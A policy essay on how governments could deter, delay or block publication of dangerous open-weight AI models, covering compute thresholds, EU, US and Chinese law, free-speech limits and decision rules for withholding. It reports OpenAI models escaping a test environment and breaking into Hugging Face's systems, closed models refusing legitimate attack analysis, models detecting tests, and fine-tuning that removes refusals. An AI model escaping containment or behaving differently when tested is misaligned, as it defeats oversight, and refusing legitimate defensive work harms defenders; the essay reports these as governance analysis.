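To sabotage a project in time, a state has to know how far along it is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's supporters admit, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the proposal's red lines are unclear and hard to monitor. Large pretraining runs may be relatively easy to sabotage, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), but if a project needs only a little post-training on an existing model, other states may get hardly any warning. Governments may also take too long to develop the means of sabotage.

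A treaty member could also hide chips. Scher and colleagues reply that leading developers need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. Governments could look for hidden chips using sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. They would have to find old chips as well as track new ones, since even a small share of the world's stock could be enough for a dangerous training run.

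They would also have to watch the chips continuously. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, so monthly inspections would be far too infrequent. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that openly broke the agreement might leave others little time to respond. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but the world would lose the AI services it already uses. The proposal would instead keep the chips and rely on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement.

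Enforcing either scheme could start a wider conflict. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China, and that most past sabotage happened in wartime. The danger could grow as developers improve their defences. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert tampering. The treaty's members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but they too could go on to disrupt a project by other means.

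*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds to critics of MAIM by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if a rival's project seemed to endanger their survival, and that stabilising measures could make such threats less dangerous. An unrestrained race also carries a risk of war, and *Against racing to AGI* notes that mutual deterrence would slow both sides. These arguments are somewhat persuasive when survival is at stake, but much less so for a single open-weight release, where the expected harm may be smaller than that of a military confrontation.

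Cheaper training weakens all measures that depend on the size of a run. Scher and colleagues cite research which found that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁴ after

ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years,

and would then fall within the limit that the treaty sets. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the operations required by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years' worth of improvement at the average rate.

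Governments could lower the threshold as methods improve, and a treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would have them review it at least once a year. But as the threshold fell, governments would have to monitor smaller clusters and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if possible. They would instead restrict research that makes training more efficient. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to check through interviews and whistleblower programmes. They admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, and that the agreement may not work if governments wait too long.

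The American chip rule has no comparable restriction on research, so a fixed limit will allow better models each year. Training a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 on 750 H100s takes about 154 days with R1's original methods. If efficiency triples each year, the same chips could do it in 51 days with methods a year newer, and in 17 days with methods two years newer.

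## Stopping a trained model from being published

Once a developer has trained a model, an enforcer can test what the model can do instead of guessing from the number of chips. It can also order the developer to withhold one set of weights, whereas a limit on computing power slows harmless projects along with dangerous ones. But the enforcer needs access to the model and a way to make the developer wait for the test results.

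### Ways to make a developer wait

| Instrument | Who has to act | How fast it works | Whom it can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify | The developer | At once, if the law adds a waiting period | Developers who obey the law |
| Mandatory testing | The developer and the testers | About a week for a first result, a month or more for a full one | The same, plus foreign firms that want access to the market |
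| Licence to publish | The developer applies, an agency decides | Weeks or months, while the weights stay private | Developers in the agency's own country |
| Court order | Government lawyers and a judge | A day or two for a temporary order | Named people and firms within the court's reach |
| Export licence | A trade ministry | At once, by letter to a named company | Mostly domestic developers |
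| Informal request | An official | Hours | Firms that want to stay on good terms with the government |

None of these does much about a thief or an anonymous insider, who will neither apply for a licence nor wait for a judge.

A duty to notify means the enforcer doesn't have to detect a planned release itself, but it can stop the release only if the law also makes the developer wait. American merger law requires both. Companies planning a large merger must notify the authorities and usually wait 30 days before completing it. If AI developers had to do the same before uploading weights, the government would spend no time on detection. The other steps in the earlier example (seven days to assess, five to decide and two to act) would take 14 days, which is 16 days less than the waiting period. If the assessment took 36 days, the government would need 43 days in total, and the waiting period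 would end before it could act.

Mandatory testing would solve a problem that the British and American testers had with Kimi K3, when Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. A law could require the developer to provide the weights on a secure machine. Testers could then fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, as users will do after publication. They would learn little about what people could do with the weights by testing the hosted version with all its safeguards in place. The drawback is that somebody could steal the extra copy.

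Without a licensing requirement, a developer can upload a model's weights at any time, and an enforcer who wants to stop publication has to act before then. Requiring a licence keeps the weights private until the agency decides, so the agency always has enough time if the developer obeys the law. The delay then falls on developers, including those whose models are harmless. The rule for missed deadlines also matters. Treating a missed deadline as refusal lets an understaffed agency block a release by doing nothing, whereas treating it as approval can let a dangerous model through because the agency was busy.

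A court order can stop only the developer it names from publishing. A judge can issue a temporary order within a day or two, and a developer who ignores it risks fines or prison for contempt of court. But the government first has to find out about the planned release, identify a law it would break, and convince the judge with whatever evidence it has by then.

Export licences are meant for transfers abroad, but a file on a public website is available in every country, so requiring a licence for weights can amount to a ban on publishing them. An article on the website Just Security objects that export controls on open models would destroy open access by forcing developers to check who their users are. It adds that the controls would do little about domestic misuse. Ending open access is the purpose of controlling a model that is too dangerous to publish, so the first objection is stronger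 against controls broad enough to cover ordinary models.

An official needs no law to ask a company to delay publishing a model, and a company with government contracts or a pending licence application will probably listen. In the United States this practice has become more organised. After President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, the administration set up a framework for reviewing advanced models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system. As of mid-October the administration had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered. A developer unsure whether a rule applies to its model may hold the model back to be safe, or may publish it and later say that it did not know.

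### What the European Union can order

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to notify regulators of certain models and gives regulators the power to restrict a model. Its heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of learning that a model will cross it. The developer of the run worked out earlier, at 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, would know from its own plans that the model would qualify, so the Commission could hear of the model months before it was finished. One reason for such early notice, according to the Act's preamble, is that compliance may be harder to enforce once a developer has released a model openly.

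Developers in this group must also test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Act exempts open-source developers from some of its paperwork, but not if their models carry systemic risk. It does not require approval before publication, so a developer that has notified the European Commission and done its own risk assessment can publish the weights without waiting for a reply.

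The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through an API or other technical means, and request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be €3 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million.

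"Recall" has a weaker meaning in the Act than in everyday speech. The Act defines the term for AI systems, the finished products built on models, as any measure that aims to get a system returned, taken out of service or disabled. If the same definition applies to models, a developer of open weights could satisfy a recall request with a serious attempt, such as deleting the official files, closing its hosted service and asking everyone who had downloaded the model to delete their copies. It would have complied even if few of them did. Özcan and colleagues consider existing rules poorly equipped for the risks of open weights. The power to restrict availability is more useful than the power to recall, provided the Commission uses it before the developer uploads the weights.

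The Commission could probably stop a developer from publishing a model's weights after a hosted launch. The Act treats API access as one way of putting a model on the market, so a company that opens its hosted version to Europeans is already subject to these powers while it prepares to publish the weights. It is less clear what the Commission could do about a model that nobody outside the company can use yet, because the Act defines a provider partly as someone who puts a model on the market. The procedure also looks slow compared with the 11 to 14 days that Moonshot and Z.AI left between hosted launch and publication in 2026, because the Commission would normally evaluate the model first and may open a formal dialogue with the developer before making its request.

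### What American law covers

The United States has no general law requiring developers to get permission before publishing weights. State laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The Commerce Department's export controls are the closest thing to a federal power over publication.

American export rules apply to technology and software sent abroad, but not to material that is already public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that technology counts as "published" once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Most open-weight models meet this condition easily. Licence terms can matter, though, according to *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the law firm WilmerHale's guide to the January 2025 control on model weights. That control, soon withdrawn, applied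 to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The Commerce Department exempted published weights because it judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed their risks.

So the rules apply while the weights are private and lapse once they are public. This makes sense for a blueprint that everyone has already seen, but it complicates any attempt to prevent publication, because publishing the files also removes them from the scope of the rules. A developer could argue that the government has no basis for requiring a license for a publication that the rules exempt. The government could reply that the files were private, and therefore controlled, when the upload began. The department could try to narrow the exemption, since it is part of its own regulations, but it would then face the free-speech objection below.

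The Commerce Department can act quickly against a single company by notifying it in an "is informed" letter that it needs a licence for a particular product. It did this in June 2026 to restrict Anthropic's newest hosted models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its authority. The law firm notes that if the department can treat models as controlled technology, the precedent could apply to far more than one or two developers.

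That order was legally doubtful for a reason that would not apply to published weights. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, theoretical or potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it under the export rules, and foreigners who send questions to a hosted model never receive its files. The government might answer that they can use the model's replies to train a similar one. It would not need that argument for published weights, because someone who downloads them in another country does receive the files. The main obstacle would instead be the publication exemption.

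Khawam advises applying export controls at the right chokepoints. This is easiest before publication, when a single company holds the files and the government can send it a letter.

### Why the developer's home country matters most

Publishing a model requires someone to upload its weights, and the government with jurisdiction over that person or company can forbid the upload, inspect the machines and make arrests. Other governments can refuse the developer access to their markets or threaten sanctions, but they usually cannot stop the upload. Weights published in one country are soon available in all the others.

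This limits what one country can achieve by acting alone. Suppose eight of the 20 developers in the earlier example are American, and each of the 20 has a 5% chance of publishing a dangerous model. If an American licensing law stopped all eight, the chance of at least one release would fall only from 64% to 46%, because the other 12 could still publish.

In the summer of 2026, for example, Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2 the day after the American government restricted Anthropic's models, according to an article on the legal website Lawfare. The two decisions were legally unrelated. American officials could have asked Z.AI or the Chinese government to keep GLM-5.2 private, but they could not have issued an order that Z.AI had to obey.

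The European Union tries to reach foreign developers by applying its law to anyone who puts a model on the European market. A foreign developer of a model with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the Union, and fines for breaking the law depend on worldwide turnover. This gives the Commission some influence over a company with European customers. A company without European customers can ignore a fine because nobody can collect it, or it can exclude Europe from its licence, as the Chinese company Tencent has done for some of its Hunyuan models. Such a clause may deter European firms from using a model, but the files can still reach Europe.

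Governments also have some power over the sites where developers upload their models. The United States could require Hugging Face, an American company, to hold very large uploads for review before making them public. A Chinese developer could use ModelScope or a torrent instead, so the rule would make foreign models less convenient to find but would not keep them private. It would work better against careless developers and small groups, who may have no other plan for distribution.

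American and European rules can therefore do little about the most capable open-weight models unless China has rules too. American opponents of regulation often assume that China never will. The article on Lawfare calls that assumption false, and events since July 2026 support the article's view.

### China's deliberations and draft controls

Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means. He infers that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. That inference is reasonable if officials assessed the models before release, which outsiders cannot easily confirm.

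Beijing has good reasons to be reluctant to block publication. Open models have made Chinese technology part of working software around the world, and Webster thinks they may bring goodwill and customers for Chinese cloud companies. They also help start-ups that have too few chips to serve every user themselves. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change the government's mind, because people in China have to pass several identity checks to reach a large audience online, and the best models need expensive hardware. But he considers it entirely possible that the models' hacking abilities will change it once they threaten Chinese interests.

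China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The options went as far as barring public release. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, dates the first Reuters report about possible export controls to 7 July. CNAS warns that officials cannot yet measure dangerous abilities reliably, so they may approve a model they should have stopped, which would then spread worldwide.

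Cheung and Wang (2026) wrote in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that by August the government seemed to be settling on three levels of control. Companies could release basic models freely, leading models would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay inside China. They attribute China's support for open weights partly to its shortage of computing power, so the policy could change if the shortage does.

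On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, including technologies for large models, agents and computing clusters (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. The ministries took comments until 15 November.

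The registration requirement took effect immediately and applies until the revised catalogue comes into force. A company must register before exporting any listed technology, and exports already under way must be registered too. The duty covers selling a technology to a foreign owner, licensing it for use abroad, and any change that puts its Chinese owner under foreign control. A developer therefore could not avoid registration by first moving the rights to a subsidiary in Singapore. On the form, the company must give the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the expected price. The form suits a sale to a known customer much better than a public upload, where the developer does not know who will download the files.

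Registration seems to be quick. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed it for open releases and overseas licensing. That was six days after the rule appeared. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about two weeks later, so the duty to register has not ended open releases. For now it works as a duty to notify, with no fixed waiting period.

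The permanent rules would add licence requirements. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, a ministry spokesperson said that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, which would let companies export almost as soon as they applied. A company would also need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, though this could be automatic too if the servers were its own. Foreigners could keep using such models through apps and APIs without a licence. The spokesperson expected most AI technology to remain free of controls.

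The list is stricter on hacking. It would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted methods for finding software vulnerabilities. The spokesperson said non-state actors could use the prohibited technology to attack critical infrastructure. American and British officials have a very similar worry about open weights. A general-purpose model that is good at hacking could plausibly fall into either category or neither. Z.AI could not publish GLM-5.3's successor abroad if officials put it in the prohibited category, but the model would probably get its automatic licence if they treated it as an ordinary large model.

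CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026) reads the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open models. The draft's terms for open source are too generous to show that this has happened. But an automatic licence still requires an application, and a ministry that sees every application before publication can start to refuse some. No other government has that power over so many leading open-weight developers. China will presumably use it to protect Chinese interests, so a model that mainly endangers foreigners could still be published.

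### The free-speech objection

American courts presume that a prior restraint, meaning an order or licensing rule that forbids publication in advance, is unconstitutional unless the government can justify it. They are more suspicious of these restraints than of later punishment because punishment after publication at least lets the public see the material and a jury judge it, whereas people outside the case may never learn what a prior restraint kept from them. Model weights raise the opposite concern, because punishment after publication comes too late to remove the copies.

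The objection matters most if weights are speech under the First Amendment, which courts have not settled. The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. The State Department refused him permission for both under its export rules. As an article on Lawfare recounts, a district court held that the paper and the program's source code were both speech, and that the export restriction on them was an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals panel upheld the decision by two votes to one in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before any final decision. From 2000, people could publish encryption source code by notifying the government instead of obtaining a licence.

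Whether Bernstein's victory helps a publisher of weights depends on why source code counted as speech. The district court reasoned that programmers write and read it as a language. Nobody reads weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers that an algorithm adjusted, and even their developer cannot say what most of them mean. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues on these grounds that weights generally express nothing, and that a law against distributing dangerous ones targets what they do. Courts have upheld restrictions of that sort even for source code. In 2001, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order barring a website from posting it, because the order was aimed at the program's function.

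Lawfare has also published the opposite view, that there is a strong case for treating language models as "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, made from a huge amount of human writing. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which would require the government to show that a restriction served a compelling interest and was no broader than necessary. Preventing a biological attack would surely count as a compelling interest. It would be hard to show that a rule covering every model above a certain size was no broader than necessary, since most of those models would be harmless.

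The argument from function seems stronger for an order against one model that has failed a test for dangerous abilities. It is weaker if officials object to a model's output on politics or history, because they are plainly regulating expression. Courts would almost certainly treat a research paper on training methods as speech, so a government might be able to stop a laboratory from publishing its model but not from explaining how to build one.

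Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible, because such a law could survive however the courts decide the question. The Supreme Court described the basic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films. A censor who wants to forbid a film must go to court and prove that the law allows the ban. Any ban before the judge rules must be brief, and the judge must rule promptly. Other decisions require clear criteria, so that officials cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant.

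An agency for model weights could work within these limits. In 1971 the Supreme Court gave customs officers 14 days to start court proceedings over imported pictures they had seized as obscene, and the courts 60 days to finish. If the same deadlines applied to weights, a seven-day preliminary assessment would leave a week to prepare the case, and a 36-day assessment could be ready before the judge decided. The requirement for clear criteria would probably be harder to meet. Testers would have to say in advance which test results justify a refusal, and update the list as models improve. If weights are speech, the unpublished American framework that Conner describes would fail this requirement.

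Informal government pressure can also violate the First Amendment. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books but sent distributors lists of those it considered objectionable, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors stopped selling the listed books. An official who hints that a laboratory will lose its export licences if it publishes a model could be challenged on the same grounds.

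### Two attempts to stop a publication in court

The *New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decision-making in Vietnam, on Sunday 13 June 1971. The newspaper had been working on the documents for about three months without the government's knowledge. Officials still moved quickly, and on Tuesday a federal judge temporarily ordered the *Times* to stop. The order lasted 15 days while the case went through three courts. On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not justified blocking publication.

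By then, the temporary order had already failed in practice. Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the papers, gave copies to other newspapers. The *Washington Post* started a series on 18 June, and the *Boston Globe* followed on 22 June. The government sued each of them, but it could only act against one newspaper at a time, and editors elsewhere could see from each order that the story was important.

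In 1979 the government did have a warning, because a draft of an article in *The Progressive*, a political magazine, reached the Department of Energy before publication. Its author, Howard Morland, had used public sources and interviews to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions. The government could rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons and lets courts forbid its disclosure. Several judges in the Pentagon Papers case had considered the lack of such a law important. A federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily blocked publication on 9 March and issued a longer order on 26 March.

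*The Progressive* obeyed, and the article stayed unpublished for more than six months. On 16 September a small newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a programmer who had pieced together much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

The speed of both orders is encouraging for an enforcer. A judge stopped the *Times* within two days of its first article, and the shortest announced window before publication in 2026, Kimi K3's 11 days, would leave time for such an order if the court could enforce it against the developer. The second case also shows how much a warning and a statute help. The United States has no law for weights like the one it had for nuclear secrets, so its lawyers would start from a weaker position than in 1979.

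Both orders failed because people they did not cover could still publish. Hansen could work out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, but nobody can reconstruct a model's exact weights that way. While only the developer has the weights, one order can therefore prevent their publication. Once testers, hosting companies or former employees also have them, the situation resembles the Pentagon Papers case, and the enforcer needs an order against people it may not know about.

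A rival can still defeat the order by publishing an equally capable model, as Hansen in effect did. The best open-weight developers are only months apart, so this could easily happen during a long case. The original developer would then ask the judge to lift the order, because its weights would add little to what anyone could already download.

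## How strong the evidence must be to stop a release

An enforcer with the power to stop a release must decide how dangerous a model has to look before using that power. It will rarely have complete evidence, because a first assessment takes about a week and cannot cover everything people might later do with the weights. Irreversibility matters to this decision because a developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot recall a published one.

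### The value of waiting

Economists studied the same asymmetry in the 1970s, when they asked whether to develop wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year showed that preserving the land has an extra value, called option value or quasi-option value, if the government expects to learn more about it later. The government can still turn a forest into farmland once it knows what the forest is worth, but it cannot turn the farmland back into the original forest.

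Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple formula for it. Adapted to an AI model, it is

E[max(W, 0)] − max(E[W], 0).

W is the net value of publishing the model, which the enforcer does not know yet, and E is the probability-weighted average over all possibilities. An enforcer that learns W before deciding will allow the release only if W is positive, so its expected value is E[max(W, 0)]. An enforcer that has to decide now can only go by the average, E[W].

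Suppose publishing a harmless model is worth 10 units, and publishing a dangerous one brings the same benefit but does 100 units of harm, for a net value of −90. If a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, releasing it has an average value of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 90 = 8, so a government that had to decide at once would allow the release. A government that could find out first would allow only a harmless model to be released, for an average value of 0.98 × 10 = 9.8. The difference, 1.8, is the option value of waiting. If finding out takes a year and the delay reduces the value by 1 unit, waiting is still better by 0.8, even though the model is very probably safe.

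The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if it cannot reduce the uncertainty. A government that holds a model back for a year without testing it loses 1 unit and learns nothing.

Some information may also come only from releasing the model. Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed that knowledge arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. For AI models this is only partly true. Testers can measure hacking ability in private, but they cannot foresee every way thousands of users will alter a model or connect it to other software. A hosted launch, or downloads limited to approved users, can reveal some of this while the developer still has some control.

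Option value is also easy to overrate. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than getting the ordinary estimates of costs and benefits right. The same is probably true of AI models, since the 1.8 units above come entirely from a guessed probability and a guessed amount of harm.

### When another developer is about to publish

Now suppose that testing cannot settle whether a model is safe to release, but defenders will fix the weaknesses it exploits within a year. If the model has a 2% chance of causing 100 units of harm during that year, holding it back avoids an expected 0.02 × 100 = 2 units of harm. If holding it back also loses 1 unit of benefit, waiting is still better than releasing it now.

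If another developer will publish an equally capable model in three months, holding back the first one prevents only a quarter of the harm, assuming that the harm builds up evenly over the year. That is 0.5 units, less than the cost, so waiting loses. In general, holding a model back is worthwhile when

p × H × s > C,

where p is the probability of harm, H its size, s the share of it that the delay prevents and C the cost of the delay.

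| Change to the example | Expected harm avoided | Cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | Hold back |
| Equal model from a rival after three months | 0.5 | 1 | Publish |
| Equal model from a rival after six months | 1 | 1 | No difference |
| Rival after three months, 5% chance of harm | 1.25 | 1 | Hold back |
| Rival after three months, delay ends then and costs a quarter as much | 0.5 | 0.25 | Hold back |

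The rival's release date reverses the result even though the model is the same. The chance of harm would have to double to 4% for the delay to be worthwhile again, and no tester can reliably tell a 2% risk from a 4% one. The result depends just as much on what the developer loses by waiting. The delay is still worthwhile if the developer can publish as soon as its rival does and loses only three months of benefits, but not if its customers move to the rival for good. An enforcer therefore needs to know nearly as much about the developer's competitors as about the model.

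Delay also affects some people more than others. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) assumes that each group finds a substitute for the withheld model at some rate λ per year, for instance by stealing or distilling the model or by using a foreign one. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), which is also the share of the model's usefulness that publication would then add for that group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, so after a year publication would add 39% for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. For a petty criminal with no other source, it would add 100%.

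Commey acknowledges that nobody has measured these rates. But the reasoning is sound, and it means that withholding a model restrains amateurs most and may have little effect on a foreign intelligence service.

### Two ways to be wrong

A government can err by stopping the release of a harmless model or by allowing the release of a dangerous one. Suppose that 20 out of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 18 dangerous ones and 49 harmless ones, so only 27% of the flagged models would be dangerous.

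Stopping all 67 may still be right. With the values used earlier, blocking the 49 harmless models loses 490 units, while blocking the 18 dangerous ones saves 18 × 90 = 1,620. But if a dangerous model did only 20 units of harm, for a net loss of 10, blocking the 18 would save 180 units, and stopping all 67 would do more harm than good. A test with this error rate could therefore be accurate enough for models that might help cause a pandemic but far too inaccurate for those that might help with fraud.

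A government that wrongly blocks a model can correct the mistake, at least in principle, by testing the model again and letting the developer publish it. In practice it may not do so, because officials take the blame for a disaster they allowed, while nobody can point to the research that a blocked model would have made possible.

A regulator that wrongly allows a release cannot correct the mistake, and it may not discover it for a long time, because a model's dangerous abilities can appear after publication. Casper and colleagues call these hidden abilities "capability overhangs". They note that a little fine-tuning, or letting a model reason for longer, has raised performance well above what developers advertised. Better software around a model can have a similar effect. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that the security firms Vidoc and Aisle used several older open-weight models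 in parallel to get results comparable to those of Claude Mythos Preview on the same software. The developers of those older models could hardly have tested for this before release.

Tse and colleagues recommend testing a model again whenever its training methods or tools change. A bad result can lead to new safeguards on a hosted model, but if the weights have been published, defenders can only use the result to learn what to prepare for.

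### What tests before release can show

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company tried to answer two questions before releasing gpt-oss-120b. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to a level of danger OpenAI calls "High" in biology, chemistry or hacking. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

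Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, modified an open-weight model as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team that had millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and found that this did not make it less capable. Then they trained it further on biology problems, using a web browser, and on hacking competitions, using a command line.

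Before OpenAI published the weights, the team tested the version intended for release and a fine-tuned version on a set of written questions about biological threats. The release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version did better than human experts. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Overall, it did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the "High" level. In biology it was only slightly ahead of existing open models, and that lead may be exaggerated because the team did not fine-tune the other models.

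Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release, although Thinking Machines describes one for its Inkling models. OpenAI's approach is clearly better than counting refusals, but it shows only what one team could do with the methods of 2025. Somebody with better methods or more specialised data may get further. Testers also have to study each model in isolation, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use open weights to look for flaws in similar closed models. Some models can now detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

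There is only poor evidence that safeguards are hard to remove, though developers may argue that theirs are. *TamperBench* (2026), which introduces a common set of tests, reports that researchers use different attacks and different measures of success. Designers of a defence often report that it withstands thousands of steps of malicious fine-tuning, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. Outsiders have usually broken the best defences within several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to Casper and colleagues.

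Filtering training data, which had looked like the most durable safeguard, is now in doubt too. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examines a model trained on filtered data that had seemed to resist tampering. An unfiltered model showed the same apparent resistance after a change to the way its weights encode its calculations, which took little compute. Filtering can still keep knowledge out of a model, but this result suggests that it may do little to slow an attacker who tries to put the knowledge back.

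A test that finds a dangerous capability is therefore much more informative than one that finds none. If testers can turn a model into a competent weapons adviser in a week, other people can too. If the testers fail, they have shown only that one team couldn't do it with one set of tools.

### The dispute over the standard of proof

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the software project Drupal, wants a government to have "extraordinary evidence" before it blocks a release. In his July 2026 essay on dri.es, he asks for clear evidence that publishing the model would make mass casualties or comparable harm much easier to cause than closed models and other available tools already do. He also asks for clear evidence that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce that danger instead of moving it to another country or website. He had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached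 that level, but he thought one eventually would.

Buytaert's condition that blocking must work is hard to argue with, because it corresponds to s in the formula above. His demand for clear evidence of danger is more debatable. When the possible harm from release is 100 times the harm from delay and no rival is close, holding back is the better choice at any probability above 1%, and few people would call a 1% risk clear evidence of danger. However, he asks for evidence that the model would make an attack much easier, which a test can provide, not proof that an attack will follow. A high bar also makes sense because officials could otherwise justify stopping almost any model by multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous harm.

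In Microsoft's open letter of July 2026, a group of companies opposes "premature restrictions" and asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for fraud, where harm builds up gradually and a government can learn from one model how to treat the next. It doesn't work for a pandemic, because by the time anyone has demonstrated the harm, people are dying and the weights have been widely copied.

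Their better argument is that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives an example from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because they treated studying an attack like launching one. The company then used the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which also let it keep the evidence on its own machines.

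The incident shows that closed models can fail a defender at a critical moment. But GLM-5.2 was already public, so the case supports keeping existing open models available more than it supports publishing every stronger one. Commey suggests alternatives, such as emergency access for identified responders or a vetted model that responders run privately.

R Street goes further and asks whether restricting one supplier controls a capability at all, or only determines who can use it easily. It points to Vidoc and Aisle, which got their results within weeks of Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview. Their speed is strong evidence against relying on secrecy for long. But specialists run those firms, and they searched software where Anthropic had already reported flaws. Making a capability hard to use still keeps it from many amateurs, who gain the most from a release in Commey's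 model.

Amodei wants mandatory safety tests instead of a ban, which puts him between prohibition and a presumption in favour of release. In his July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, he notes that weights cannot be withdrawn once released, but he wants the tests to determine whether open models pose an extra risk. He agrees with Brookings that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models is the wrong solution, since the people he fears are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that a month earlier he had called on governments to block dangerous models as they ground unsafe aircraft.

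The main difficulty with this position is that tests cannot answer every question Amodei wants them to answer. Whether a release helps attackers more than defenders depends on how fast hospitals install updates and how many criminals lack an alternative, and no benchmark measures either. He also accepts that testing would have to include China to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons, because it too would suffer from a pandemic.

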